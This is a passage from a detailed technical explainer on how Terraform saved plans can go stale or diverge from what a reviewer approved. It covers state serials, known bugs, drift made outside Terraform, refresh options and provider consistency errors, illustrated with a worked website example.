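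A single apply can also raise the serial by more than one. In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform saves the state at intervals during an apply so that a crash loses less of the record, and each new version gets a higher serial. One user's plan became stale during its own apply, probably because Terraform had already stored an intermediate version. The apply later failed, and the plan stayed stale.

### Why an unrelated change cancels an approval

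The whole state has one serial. If a colleague adds a comment to another DNS record in the same workspace at noon, the serial rises to 42 and the website's plan becomes stale, although the change has nothing to do with the web server. Somebody then has to make a new plan and get it approved, even if it is identical to the old one.

How often this happens depends on how many people share the state. Suppose other engineers apply changes at random times, on average twice per eight-hour day. If a plan waits five hours, an average of 1.25 other applies happen in that time, and the chance of none is e<sup>−1.25</sup>, or about 29%. If the team splits the state into four parts with equal shares of the changes, the chance rises to about 73%. Cutting the review to one hour would raise it to about 78% without any splitting. These figures are rough, because real changes cluster in working hours and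 around releases, but they show why a plan is more likely to go stale when a large state is shared and review is slow.

A finer check would compare only the resources that the plan touches or depends on, but the way Terraform applies a saved plan makes that difficult. According to comments in HashiCorp's 1.12.2 code, the apply starts from the state recorded in the plan, not the one Terraform has just fetched. Suppose the colleague's change at noon had created a monitoring alarm, which is listed in the state at serial 42 but not at 41. If Terraform accepted the website's plan anyway, it would start from the old state, replace the web server and store a new state without the alarm. The alarm would keep running at Amazon, but Terraform would have no record of it and might try to create it again.

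The check therefore protects the state as well as the approval. To accept plans after unrelated changes, Terraform would have to merge the plan's old copy of the state with the new state, and a mistake in the merge could be worse than a second round of review. A stale plan also can't be updated. If a user passes a saved plan to `terraform plan`, Terraform 1.2.3 stops with the error "Can't re-plan a saved plan".

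As a useful side effect, the same coarseness normally limits an approval to one use. After the pipeline applies the website's plan, the state's serial is past 41, so applying the same file again fails. If a build server accidentally reruns its last job, it will not replace the new server with another one. The exceptions are plans that left the state unchanged, which can usually be applied again. These include plans with nothing to do and plans whose apply failed before Terraform stored anything, for instance because the credentials had expired.

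### When the labels match but the state does not

The check relies on two versions with the same lineage and serial being identical. Terraform normally ensures this by raising the serial for each new version, but people can violate the assumption.

Suppose a colleague replaces the web server at noon for an urgent repair, which raises the state's serial to 42. At one o'clock somebody concludes that the new state file is damaged and restores the previous version from the storage bucket's history. The restored file is an exact copy, with the same lineage and serial 41. At three Terraform accepts the plan made at ten. It tries to delete the original server, which no longer exists, and creates a new one. The server from the noon repair keeps running, but nothing in the state refers to it.

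After the apply, the new state gets serial 42, which this lineage has already used. If another engineer saved a plan from the first version 42, between noon and one, that plan will now pass the check against the second version 42.

Terraform has some protection against restoring an old state, but only when the restore goes through Terraform. HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* explains that `terraform state push`, the command for uploading a state by hand, won't overwrite a state that has a higher serial or a different lineage. The `-force` option turns off both checks. Restoring the file in the bucket's web console bypasses them.

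A failed save can have a similar effect. If Terraform replaces the web server but cannot reach the storage bucket at any point during the apply, the bucket still contains the state with serial 41. In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform then writes the new state to a local file and warns that another `terraform apply` "will create a forked state". The stale-plan check does not catch this because the serial and lineage in the bucket still match those in the plan file. A pipeline that automatically retries failed jobs could therefore apply the same plan again and build a second new server.

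Terraform could in principle skip the check for some backends. In HashiCorp's 1.2.3 code, it makes the comparison only if the component that handles the backend's state can report a lineage and a serial. This ability was optional, and remained so in version 1.4.7. A code comment describes the comparison as "an additional safety check". The older package documentation calls the function that reports the lineage and serial "of little use" outside testing and logging, although the stale-plan check depends on it.

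The gap appears to be theoretical for the common backends. The code for local files reports both labels, and users of Azure and Amazon S3 storage have received the stale-plan error, so Terraform must be making the comparison there too. A team with an unusual backend can check by saving a plan, applying some other change and then trying to apply the plan.

### Remote states that began at serial 0

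The two known failures of the check itself both involve plans for new infrastructure. Before the first apply there is no stored state, so the plan has serial 0 and no lineage, and the check can compare only the serial.

In the first failure, the serial didn't change when it should have. In *make remote state initial behavior the same as local state*, yardbirdsax (2023) found that Terraform gave a new state the serial 0 in remote storage but a higher serial in a local file. A plan made before the remote state existed therefore still matched that state after the plan's first apply.

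According to the title of the original bug report, number 30670, the stale-plan error did not appear with an S3 backend until the third apply of the same plan file. Suppose the company is setting up its website for the first time, and the plan creates the server, the firewall rule and the DNS record, but the DNS request fails.

| Apply of the same file | Serial in the plan | Serial in the bucket | Result |
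|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | No state yet | Terraform creates the server, fails on the DNS record and stores a state with serial 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | Terraform wrongly accepts the plan and overwrites the stored state |
| Third | 0 | Above 0 | "Saved plan is stale" |

On the second apply, Terraform starts from the empty state in the plan, so it tries to create everything again. If Amazon allows it, the company ends up with two servers, and the stored state lists only the second. The first keeps running and costing money until somebody notices it on a bill. An engineer could easily cause this by accident, because it is natural to rerun a command after a DNS request fails.

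yardbirdsax's fix made new remote states start above 0 as well, so that the second apply fails. Another contributor, nmische, confirmed by hand that it worked with S3. yardbirdsax suspected that the bug affected every kind of remote state, and jbardin, who merged the fix on 7 February 2023, agreed that it was not specific to S3. The fix was meant for version 1.4, and jbardin also added it to a pending patch release of 1.3. HCP Terraform (then called Terraform Cloud) used separate code for its states. nmische pointed out that it might have the same problem, and jbardin left it for a later change.

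### A plan applied to the wrong empty workspace

The other failure lasted longer. SarahFrench reported it during the development of version 1.15 as number 37954, *Confusing behaviour when applying a plan against a workspace that doesn't match the plan*. The plan file had always recorded its workspace, but Terraform didn't compare that name with the workspace selected at apply time. It relied on serial and lineage to catch any mix-up.

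SarahFrench tested three combinations. In each, the user saves a plan in workspace A, switches to workspace B and applies the file there.

| Case | State of A when planning | State of B when applying | Result before 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty, so the plan only creates objects | Empty | The apply succeeds and stores the new state in B |
| 2 | Empty, so the plan only creates objects | Has a state | "Saved plan is stale" |
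| 3 | Has a state, and the plan changes existing objects | Empty | Error about a different lineage |

In case 1, both workspaces are empty, so they have no labels that could tell them apart. Terraform creates exactly the objects that the reviewer approved, but it records them in the wrong workspace, and the output doesn't show which workspace it used. If somebody later plans in workspace A, Terraform finds no state there and proposes to create the whole website again.

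Terraform stopped in time in the other two cases, but its messages pointed to the wrong cause. In case 2, Terraform reported that another operation had changed the state, when the user was actually looking at a different state. Workspace B had a lineage and the plan had none, yet Terraform reported a serial mismatch, so it must have skipped the lineage comparison in step 3. In case 3, both the serial and the lineage differed, and Terraform reported the lineage mismatch, which shows that it compares lineage first.

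The missing comparison was easy to overlook because a comment in the source code described it as if it existed. According to the comment, the function that prepares the backend for a saved plan would "check that it matches the currently-selected workspace name". SarahFrench searched the code's history for a version that did this and found none. An earlier change had added a check on the workspace's name, but only to make sure it was valid.

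SarahFrench's fix (2025), which HashiCorp merged on 3 February 2026, added the comparison. HashiCorp's release notes list it in version 1.15.0, dated 29 April 2026. From that version on, Terraform rejects the plan in all three cases. The error message includes the planned and selected workspaces, a warning that the state could end up "in an unexpected location", and the command for switching back. On versions up to 1.14, a pipeline that sets up several new workspaces from the same configuration needs its own check that each plan is applied in the right workspace.

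With most backends, a user can change the working directory's selected workspace between plan and apply. HCP Terraform takes the workspace from the configuration instead, so SarahFrench concluded that its users couldn't cause this mismatch by accident. She did find a related source of confusion when a team stores its state in HCP Terraform but runs Terraform on its own machines. If an engineer edits the workspace name in the configuration after saving a plan, Terraform ignores the edit and applies the plan to the original workspace. The reviewer gets what they approved, but the engineer may believe that the change went to the newly named workspace.

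### Rejecting an upload: HTTP 412

HCP Terraform and its self-hosted version, Terraform Enterprise, have a separate rule for when a program uploads a new version of the state. The upload's serial must be higher than the current version's. Otherwise, according to HashiCorp's support site, the server rejects the upload with HTTP status code 412, "Precondition Failed". If the current serial is 42, the server accepts an upload with serial 43 and rejects one with serial 41 or 42.

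This upload rule also uses the serial, but it requires the new state's serial to be higher than the stored one, so that an older state can't replace a newer one. It doesn't involve a plan or an approval. The stale-plan check instead requires the serials to be equal, and it runs before Terraform changes anything. An apply uploads its results after it has changed real infrastructure, so if the upload fails with a 412 error, the changes stay in place but the stored state doesn't record them.

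A user can also easily satisfy the rule without meeting its purpose. The server checks the serial in the upload request, not the one inside the state file, so the two can differ. The error message says to update to the latest state first, but HashiCorp's support page says to look up the current serial and resend the request with a higher one. HashiCorp's instructions for uploading a modified state by hand also say to lock the workspace before sending the file, which helps.

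A serial can protect newer work only if it shows which version the uploader started from. Suppose an engineer downloads the state at serial 41 to repair it, and a colleague's apply raises the server's serial to 42 in the meantime. If the engineer adds one to 41 and uploads the repaired file as 42, the server rejects it. If a script instead looks up the current serial just before the upload, it would send the same file as 43, and the server would accept it, overwriting the colleague's state.

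## Changes made outside Terraform between approval and apply

The stale-plan check misses changes made in Amazon's web console, by a script that calls Amazon's API, or by an Amazon service that adjusts its own settings. Terraform stores no new version of the state after these changes, so the serial stays at 41. The check also misses a change that a colleague makes with Terraform from a different workspace, because that apply raises only the other workspace's serial.

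Suppose the company speeds up its process, so that the website's plan is only 65 minutes old when the pipeline applies it:

| Time | Event | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Terraform reads the real objects and saves the plan | 41 |
| 10:30 | An administrator changes something in the web console | 41 |
| 11:00 | The colleague reads the plan and approves it | 41 |
| 11:05 | The pipeline applies the plan, which passes the stale-plan check | 41 at the check, higher afterwards |

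By 11:00 the plan has been out of date for half an hour, and the colleague cannot tell from reading it.

### What Terraform reads during the apply

Terraform does not read the real objects again before changing them. In HashiCorp's source code for version 1.4.7, the function that creates or updates a resource works in this order:

1. It takes the planned change from the plan.
2. It takes the object's current attributes from the state, not from Amazon.
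3. It has the provider plan the change again, now with any values that became known during the apply.
4. It compares the new planned change with the saved one and stops if they are incompatible.
5. It has the provider carry out the change.

None of these steps calls the provider's function for reading an object. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *How should Read() signal that a resource has vanished*, the read function runs during planning, the update function runs during the apply, and "any amount of time" can pass between the two.

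Step 4 compares two planned changes that both start from the attributes Terraform read at 10:00, so it does not check for drift. According to a comment in the code, a mismatch usually indicates a bug in the provider.

Adding a *postcondition*, a test that the configuration's author attaches to a resource, doesn't help either. If the plan doesn't change a resource, such as the firewall rule, Terraform runs the test during the apply without first reading the resource's current state. A postcondition requiring the rule to allow web traffic would pass at 11:05 even if somebody had closed the port at 10:30.

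A provider's own code may still read an object before updating or deleting it, so what happens to the 10:30 edit depends on the provider, the vendor's API, and the action in the plan.

### An object deleted at 10:30

If the administrator deletes one of the website's three objects, the planned action determines the result:

| Deleted object | Planned action | Result at 11:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Replace | The delete step finds nothing to delete, and Terraform creates the new server |
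| DNS record | Update | The apply should fail, unless the provider recreates the record |
| Firewall rule | None | The apply succeeds and the rule stays missing |

HashiCorp recommends that a provider's delete function ignore an error caused by the object no longer existing, since the object is gone either way. For updates, the advice is the opposite. hQnVyLRx asked in *When the API doesn't recognize the object ID during `Update()`* what a provider should do if somebody deletes an object by hand after the plan, and listed five options, including recreating it. jbardin, the developer who merged the serial fix for remote states, replied that the provider should return an error, because an apply "should never do anything which was not recorded in the plan". A recreated object's identifier and other attributes would also usually differ from those in the plan.

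This is guidance for people who write providers, and Terraform can't enforce it. Amazon's DNS API has an operation that updates a record if it exists and creates it if it doesn't. A provider that uses this operation would recreate the deleted record without any error. If the provider does return an error, Terraform will already have replaced the web server, because the DNS record depends on the server.

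The missing firewall rule is the worst of the three cases. The plan has no action for the rule, so Terraform never contacts Amazon about it. The new server starts, the DNS record points to it, and Terraform reports success, but no visitor can reach the site. A new plan would have revealed the missing rule. A reply to OrNovo in *Recreate a resource in a case of manual deletion* explains that the provider reports a missing object as null during the refresh, and Terraform then proposes to create it.

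### An edit to an attribute that the plan changes

Suppose the new image turns out to be faulty, and at 10:30 the administrator points the DNS record to a backup server at 198.51.100.7. The plan also changes that record, so at 11:05 Terraform replaces the backup server's address with the new server's, and visitors go to the faulty server.

The result is the same whether the provider sends the whole record or only the changed fields, because both requests include the address. Afterwards, nothing in Terraform's records shows that the edit existed. The stored address changes directly from 203.0.113.10 to the new one, and the next refresh shows no difference between the record and the state. Only Amazon's logs would show the backup server's address.

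Whether this is correct depends on what the colleague approved. If they approved the result, a DNS record that points to the new server, Terraform did what they approved. But the plan showed a change from one value to another, and a colleague who saw `203.0.113.10` on the left of the arrow might reasonably assume that Terraform would make the change only if the record still had that value. Terraform doesn't require this.

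HTTP's standard `If-Match` header lets a program ask a server to accept an update only if the object is still the version the program read earlier. A Terraform provider could use this header to have the server reject the outdated DNS update, but only if the vendor's API supports it.

### An edit to an attribute that the plan leaves alone

The DNS record also has a *time to live*, which is how many seconds other computers may remember the address. The configuration sets it to 300. At 10:30 the administrator lowers it to 60, which is sensible before a move because visitors will pick up the new address sooner. The plan changes the record's address but not its time to live.

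If the provider sends the whole record, it overwrites the edit with the old value of 300. If it sends only the changed fields, the edit survives. HashiCorp allows both. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a document for provider developers from version 1.13.3, Terraform gives the provider the object's earlier attributes so that it can make more "surgical" changes where the API supports them. Those attributes date from 10:00, so a provider that sends only changed fields compares 300 with 300, finds no difference and leaves the field out.

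Vendors' APIs differ in the same way. Google's design rules for its own APIs recommend partial updates (HTTP PATCH) and strongly discourage updates that only replace the full object. Even an API that supports partial updates can overwrite everything if the provider doesn't list the fields to change. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.apigateway v1.types.UpdateApiRequest* describes an update request in which this list is optional, and the service overwrites all fields if it is missing. Amazon's DNS API takes complete records, so the website's time to live would go back to 300.

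The plan does not show which fields the provider will send. If the plan shows one changed attribute and hides four unchanged ones, a reviewer may assume that Terraform will leave those four alone, but it may write all five.

A provider that sends only the changed fields can leave a record's time to live at 60 when the plan had 300. HashiCorp requires the object a provider returns after an update to match every value fixed in the plan. If the provider reads the record back from the vendor and returns 60, it breaks this rule, and Terraform can report an error after the update has succeeded. If it returns the planned 300 without reading the record, the apply succeeds, but the state is wrong until the next refresh. Providers built with HashiCorp's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors, so they may store the 60 without any message.

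Terraform sends nothing about the website's firewall rule, so if the administrator opened an extra port in it at 10:30, the port stays open. Terraform replaces the web server completely, so if the administrator moved it to a larger machine, Terraform destroys that machine and creates one of the planned size.

### A conflicting object created at 10:30

Suppose the plan also creates a DNS record for `shop.example.com`, and at 10:30 the administrator creates the same record by hand. The result depends on how the vendor handles a request to create something that already exists:

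- If names must be unique, the vendor rejects the request and the apply fails, possibly after Terraform has made other changes.
- If names need not be unique, the company ends up with two objects, and Terraform manages only one of them. This is what would happen if the administrator started a second web server from `ami-2222`.
- If the vendor's API treats creation as "create or replace", Terraform overwrites the administrator's object.

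Another refresh would not have caught the conflict, because Terraform refreshes only the objects in its state. The state has no entry for the record the administrator created, so a new plan at 11:04 would still propose to create `shop.example.com`. Somebody has to import an existing object, by giving its identifier, before Terraform can manage it.

### Why a refresh can miss drift

Even for objects in the state, HashiCorp calls the refresh a "best effort". Some attributes, commonly passwords, are *write-only*, meaning the vendor accepts a value but never returns it. If an administrator changes a database password by hand, the provider cannot detect the change. Vendors also add features that older provider versions do not support. If a team pins its provider versions, a new "block all traffic" switch could be turned on for weeks without any plan showing it.

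Terraform also cannot detect drift in an attribute that the provider's code doesn't update, so HashiCorp's *Detecting Drift* tells developers to record every attribute in a resource's definition each time they read the object. A refresh covers only attributes, so it would not detect a customer's files copied onto the web server.

The provider also has to distinguish drift from *normalization*, where the vendor returns the same value in a different form. For example, the configuration might contain `www.example.com` while Amazon returns `www.example.com.` with a final dot. HashiCorp requires the provider to return the value as the user wrote it, since otherwise Terraform would treat the name as changed and might propose changes to everything that uses it. If the value really is different, the provider must return the vendor's version. Terraform's core doesn't interpret the values, so it relies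 on the provider's developers to make this distinction correctly. Mistakes can hide real edits or produce so many false drift notices that reviewers learn to ignore them.

A refresh can also report drift that isn't there. In a HashiCorp tutorial, readers change the provider's region from `us-east-2` to `us-west-2`, so Terraform looks for the server in the wrong region and reports it as deleted. HashiCorp's support site describes a similar problem with the provider that manages HCP Terraform itself. If that provider lacks permission to read existing objects, Terraform reports outside changes and proposes to create the objects again. An approver who sees an unexpected deletion in the drift notice should check the credentials and region before approving a replacement.

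The readable plan also omits some of the drift that a refresh finds. In *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, ikhan added a tag to a server and a rule to a security group, Amazon's name for a set of firewall rules. The tag appeared in the normal plan, but the extra rule appeared only with `-refresh-only`. This is probably because the provider can fill in some optional attributes. If the configuration leaves such an attribute unset, Terraform keeps the value it last read, so it accepts the extra rule and proposes no change. A port opened by hand can therefore be missing from the plan that a reviewer sees, even when the refresh worked correctly.

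### Choosing what to refresh

Terraform's refresh options determine how much outside change it can find when it makes the plan. None of them makes it read the objects again at 11:05. For the website they work as follows:

| Option | Objects read at 10:00 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All three | Slow on large workspaces |
| `-minimal-refresh` (new in 1.17) | Web server and DNS record | Misses earlier edits to the firewall rule |
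| `-refresh=false` | None | Relies entirely on stored attributes |
| `-refresh-only` | All three | Proposes no changes to the infrastructure, so the team needs a second plan |

How long the default refresh takes depends heavily on the workspace. In the forum thread *Flow for executing small changes via -target, detecting small changes*, deitch, a consultant, reported refreshes that took hours and a current client with about 25,000 resources. Another participant kept each state to a few thousand resources at most, and even the more complex ones refreshed in a couple of minutes. linouk23 reported a five-hour plan in *Unusual API Call Patterns When Managing Over 10,000 Resources* (2025).

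Lookups alone probably don't explain those five hours, since 10,000 lookups at 0.3 seconds each, run ten at a time, take about five minutes. A reply to linouk23 suggested that Terraform might be spending much of the remaining time on the dependency graph, which can have millions of connections at that size, and recommended a newer version with performance improvements. Turning off the refresh would not remove that work. A plan this slow also widens the time gap, because some readings may be hours old before anyone can start reviewing it.

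In deitch's thread, one of Terraform's developers described `-refresh=false` as a promise by the user that nobody has changed the managed resources outside Terraform since the last run. Terraform still reads *data sources*, objects it looks up but doesn't manage, because they are expected to change. According to another reply, applying a saved plan made with this option may fail or have unexpected effects if the promise is false.

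`-minimal-refresh` requires a weaker promise, because the reviewer still gets recent values for the web server and the DNS record, which have proposed changes. But if somebody deleted the firewall rule at 9:30, its stored attributes still match the configuration, so Terraform proposes no change to the rule and doesn't check whether it still exists. The option saves the most time, and leaves the most objects unread, on large workspaces where few resources change.

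A refresh-only plan shows differences between the real objects and the stored state without proposing to undo them. HashiCorp suggests using it when somebody has intentionally changed an object by hand, for instance during an incident. Applying such a plan updates the state, which allows the stale-plan check to catch the drift. If the administrator runs `terraform apply -refresh-only` after the 10:30 edit and accepts the difference, Terraform stores a new state with serial 42, and the website's plan becomes stale.

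A pipeline could do the same automatically just before every apply, but this would be risky because, if the region setting were wrong, it would treat every server as deleted and remove them all from the state. It is safer for the pipeline to run a refresh-only plan and stop if it finds any changes. This check can still raise false alarms, because Terraform compares the real objects with the stored state, not with the refreshed copy in the plan file. If somebody resized the web server last week and the 10:00 refresh already found the change, the refresh-only plan at 11:04 reports it again.

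### Making a new plan just before the apply

A more exact method is to make a second normal plan at 11:04 and compare it with the approved one. Each plan file records when it was made, so the two files will differ even if nothing has changed. The pipeline therefore has to compare the resource changes in the JSON versions.

A script that compares the saved plan with a new one should compare the old values as well as the actions and new values. If the administrator pointed the DNS record to the backup server, both plans contain an update of the same record to an unknown address. They differ only in the `before` value, which is 203.0.113.10 in one plan and 198.51.100.7 in the other. A script that compares only actions would let the apply go ahead. A deleted firewall rule is easier to catch because the new plan contains an extra creation. The hand-made `shop.example.com` record causes no difference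 between the plans.

If the plans match, the pipeline can apply the approved file, and the period in which an edit could go unnoticed shrinks from 65 minutes to about one. If they differ, the colleague has to review the new plan. The comparison adds one refresh to each apply, which is trivial for the website but could be impractical for linouk23's workspace. A pipeline that makes a new plan and applies it without comparing avoids acting on old readings but may make changes that nobody approved.

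### Limiting the age of a plan

Terraform accepts a plan of any age, but a team can have its pipeline check when a plan was made and reject old ones. If people edit the website by hand at random times, on average once per 40-hour working week, the chance of at least one edit between plan and apply is about 12% for a five-hour gap, 3% for 65 minutes and 0.4% for ten minutes. A team can estimate its own rate by running a refresh-only plan every night and counting the new differences.

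An age limit on saved plans needs no extra API calls, but it pressures reviewers to hurry. A ten-minute limit is reasonable for a plan that changes one DNS record, but it would encourage people to approve a plan without reading it if the plan replaces forty servers.

### Closing other routes of change

HashiCorp advises people who use `-auto-approve` to prevent changes outside Terraform. That advice applies at least as strongly to saved plans, because more time usually passes between when Terraform reads the objects and when it changes them. A company could give its engineers read-only access to Amazon's web console and let only the pipeline make changes. It would still need an emergency account for urgent repairs, and a rule that whoever uses the account discards any plans waiting for approval.

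Blocking manual changes in the console does not stop automated ones. IBM, HashiCorp's owner, gives an example on its support site in which the desired number of processors in an Amazon computing service goes from 0 to 2. The service adjusts this number itself as work arrives. Terraform's `ignore_changes` setting keeps it from trying to correct such an attribute, but an apply can still overwrite the value. If the plan recorded 0 and the provider sends the whole object to change something else, it can send the old 0 too.

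Changes can also come from other Terraform workspaces. Splitting a large state makes plans go stale less often, but Terraform can then no longer reject a plan because of a relevant change in another part. If the company moved its firewall rules into a separate workspace, a colleague could close the web port there at 10:30, through a properly reviewed plan, and the website's plan would still pass the stale-plan check at 11:05. deitch similarly noted that running Terraform on one part of a split environment in effect means accepting that "other parts might have changed".

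## Values and effects that are settled only during apply

Even if nobody changes the website between 10:00 and 11:05, the plan that the colleague approves is missing some values, such as the DNS record's new address. Terraform fills them in during the apply by planning each resource again, and it checks that the new plan agrees with the approved one. The check doesn't cover everything an apply can do, because some actions, such as running a script on the new server, don't appear in the plan.

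### Planning each resource twice

Terraform plans a change to a resource by calling the provider's `PlanResourceChange` function twice, according to HashiCorp's developer documentation for version 1.13.3. The first call happens before the approval, when the configuration may contain placeholders for unknown values, and returns the *initial plan*. The second happens during the apply, after Terraform has finished everything the resource depends on. By then the configuration has no unknown values, and the call returns the *final plan*, which the provider carries out.

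For the website's DNS record, the process goes like this:

1. At 10:00 the provider plans the record with a placeholder for the address. The initial plan has the name `www.example.com`, a time to live of 300 and an unknown address.
2. At 11:05 Terraform deletes the old server and creates the new one. Amazon gives it the address 203.0.113.25.
3. Terraform evaluates `aws_instance.web.public_ip` again, using the copy of the configuration in the plan file, and gets 203.0.113.25.
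4. The provider plans the record again with that address, which gives the final plan.
5. Terraform compares the final plan with the initial one. If they are compatible, the provider updates the record at Amazon.
6. The provider returns the record's new attributes. Terraform compares them with the final plan and stores them in the state.

The colleague sees only the result of step 1. Terraform makes the step 5 comparison separately for each resource, just before changing it, so it has already replaced the server by the time it checks the DNS record.

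### What must stay the same

HashiCorp's rules for an attribute depend on whether its value is known:

- If the initial plan has a known value, the final plan must have the identical value.
- If the initial plan has an unknown value, the final plan may leave it unknown or give it any value of the right type.
- If the final plan has a known value, the finished object must have the identical value.
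- If the final plan has an unknown value, the finished object must have a known value, which can again be any value of the right type.

| Attribute | Initial plan, 10:00 | Final plan, 11:05 | Finished object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's image | `ami-2222` | `ami-2222` | `ami-2222` |
| Server's address | Unknown | Unknown | 203.0.113.25 |
| DNS record's time to live | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| DNS record's address | Unknown | 203.0.113.25 | 203.0.113.25 |

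"Any value of the right type" is a weak limit. The record's address is text, so the comparison with the initial plan would accept 198.51.100.7, or a word that isn't an address. A separate rule about the configuration ties the record to the new server. If the user has set an attribute, the provider must plan exactly that value, though it may keep the previous value if the difference has no practical effect, such as extra spaces in a JSON text. At 11:05 the configuration's expression gives 203.0.113.25, so the provider must plan that address.

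The configuration doesn't set the server's own address, so no such rule limits it, and Terraform accepts whatever Amazon assigns. A postcondition can narrow the range, for example by requiring the address to start with `203.0.113.`. In HashiCorp's code for version 1.4.7, Terraform tests the postcondition after creating and recording the server, and a failure can block further progress. The site would still be down, but Terraform wouldn't send its visitors to an unexpected address.

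### When the action changes

Terraform also compares the action in the two plans. The 1.4.7 code treats changes of action as follows:

| Initial plan | Final plan | What Terraform does |
|---|---|---|
| Update | No action | Continues without changing the object |
| Update | Delete, then create | Stops with "Provider produced inconsistent final plan" |
| Create, then delete | Delete, then create | Stops with "Terraform produced inconsistent final plan" |

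An update may become no action if the unknown value turns out to be the same as the old one. If Amazon happened to give the new server the address 203.0.113.10, the DNS record would already be correct.

An update that turns into a replacement is more serious for an approver because it destroys something that was supposed to survive under the plan. A provider developer described a problem with replacement in the HashiCorp forum thread *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?*. The provider replaced a resource if a certain attribute changed. For one user, the attribute was unknown during planning, so the provider planned a replacement, but the value turned out not to have changed.

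austin.valle suggested asking for a replacement only when the value is known. The developer objected that the user would already have approved the plan by then, and that "springing" a replacement on them seemed "a little late". austin.valle replied that Terraform wouldn't carry it out. It would stop with an error reporting that the provider had changed the action from `Update` to `DeleteThenCreate`. A new plan would then show the replacement, because the value would be known, and the user could approve or reject it.

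The developer therefore had to choose how the provider should plan for an unknown value. It could assume the value will change and plan a replacement, which Terraform would carry out once approved, even if it was unnecessary. Or it could wait for the value and plan a less drastic change, which might then fail partway through the apply. The developer leaned towards waiting, because few configurations would have both an unknown value and a real change to it. For a database, I expect most approvers would prefer the failure, since they can make a new plan but may not be able to recover data lost in a replacement.

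The order of creation and deletion in a replacement also matters, because it determines whether visitors can reach a server in the meantime. In another forum thread, *This is a bug in the provider*, a user's plan called for creating a new object before deleting the old one, but the final plan reversed the order. Terraform stopped and attributed the problem to the provider. The 1.4.7 code still stops, but describes a reversed order as a bug in Terraform itself.

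### "Provider produced inconsistent final plan"

Terraform reports this error when step 5 fails, which can be some time into an apply. *Provider produced inconsistent final plan*, by ralvarezmar, describes a case from Terraform 1.2.3. The saved plan called for changing a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers) on Microsoft's Azure and writing the cluster's connection details to a local file. The cluster change succeeded after 13 minutes and 20 seconds. Terraform then planned the file again, found that its content differed from the initial plan, and stopped.

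The content was sensitive, so the error message showed only that the values were inconsistent, not what had changed. When ralvarezmar ran the apply again, it worked. Another user got the same error on each Kubernetes upgrade in a series from version 1.26.3 to 1.28.3, and each time the next run succeeded. This would be expected if the upgrade changed the connection details and the initial plan had wrongly listed the old ones as known. A new plan made after the upgrade would start from the right details.

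From the approver's point of view, the check worked, because Terraform didn't write a file whose content contradicted the plan. But Terraform stopped only after it had upgraded the cluster, the larger of the two changes, and the upgrade stayed in place.

### "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply"

The comparison in step 6 happens after the real object has changed, so it can't prevent a mismatch. In HashiCorp's 1.4.7 code, Terraform has the provider make the change, waits for it to return the finished object, and then compares that object with the final plan. If a value that was known in the final plan is different, Terraform reports "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply".

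*Is there a way to avoid produced inconsistent result after apply?* describes how the developer of the provider for TiDB Cloud, a database service, got this error during ordinary updates. The provider used a setting that copies an attribute's old value into the plan, so the plan listed the database cluster's status as `available`. When a user updated the cluster, the service changed the status to `modifying`, and the provider returned that. The error occurred because the returned status didn't match the plan, even though nothing had gone wrong with the update.

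The remedy is to mark the status as unknown in the plan, as HashiCorp advises for any value that a provider cannot predict. This makes the plan more accurate but slightly less informative, because it adds another "known after apply" entry that the reviewer will skip over.

The error can also point to a difference that an approver would care about. On HashiCorp's forum, abdulelrahwan described a service that enforces its own minimum. For example, if a user sets a field called `maximum` to 5 and the service needs at least 12, the service silently uses 12. abdulelrahwan considered this acceptable and didn't want to copy the service's rule into the provider, because the rule might change. But someone who approved a limit of 5 servers, say, would want to know that the company may now be paying for 12.

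DNS records can also have this problem. In November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) listed a fix for an "inconsistent apply error" in the DNS records that its provider manages.

After reporting the error, Terraform still saves the object that the provider returned, so the state reflects what happened as far as the provider knows. If Terraform had just created the object, it also marks the object as *tainted*, so the next plan will propose to destroy and recreate it. For example, if the provider returned the new web server with a small mistake in one attribute, the server would be running, but the next plan would propose to replace it. An approver who didn't know about the earlier error might wonder why.

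### Objects that are "now absent"

One version of the error reads "Root resource was present, but now absent", meaning that the provider returned no object. HashiCorp's support site gives the example of a network access rule on Amazon and explains that the cause is often a delay in the cloud service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run their services on many machines, and a new object may take a moment to reach all of them. The service reports that it has created the rule, the provider immediately requests the rule's attributes, and the request reaches a machine that doesn't have the rule yet. Some providers, but not all, wait and try again.

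The rule may therefore exist at Amazon without appearing in the state. An engineer who reads "absent" and recreates it could get two rules or a duplicate error. HashiCorp suggests first looking for the object in the vendor's console. If it exists, the engineer can import it into the state, or delete it by hand and let Terraform recreate it.

Besides a delay, a fault in the provider can cause this error. *Provider produced an unexpected new value for was present, but now absent* describes a custom provider that builds storage clusters on Amazon. It built each cluster successfully but then always ended with this error. A delay would probably not cause the error every time, so a fault in the provider is more likely.

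### Providers built on the original development kit

HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.12 Compatibility for Providers* explains that up to version 0.11, Terraform accepted and saved whatever the provider returned, even if it contradicted a known value in the plan. Version 0.12 introduced a check for such contradictions. HashiCorp didn't enforce it on providers that used its development kit of the time, because contradictions were already "quite common" in existing providers, though HashiCorp gives no count.

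The exemption still existed in version 1.4.7. If a provider built on the old kit returns a result that contradicts the plan, Terraform writes a warning to its log and continues. *Resources*, a HashiCorp page for provider developers, notes that most people run Terraform with logging turned off, so they don't see the warning. In the page's example, a user sets an attribute to `value`, the provider stores `VALUE`, and the apply succeeds. A developer in the forum thread *Framework* recalled that with the old kit Terraform created the object without an error and showed the difference only at the next plan, after the approved change had been applied.

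Providers built with the old kit also have more freedom during planning. A provider must normally plan exactly the value in the configuration, and this rule ties the website's DNS record to the new server. If a provider built with the old kit breaks the rule, Terraform logs the violation but does not treat it as an error.

However, the comparison between the initial and final plans has no such exemption in the 1.4.7 code. As a result, Terraform may ignore a provider's mistake at first and then report it for a different resource. Suppose the engineer keeps the old server but makes it larger, and lowers the DNS record's time to live in the same plan. The server's provider uses the old kit and wrongly predicts that the address will stay at 203.0.113.10. During the apply:

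1. Amazon restarts the server with the address 203.0.113.25.
2. Terraform notices that this contradicts the plan, but only logs a warning.
3. The provider plans the DNS record again, now with 203.0.113.25.
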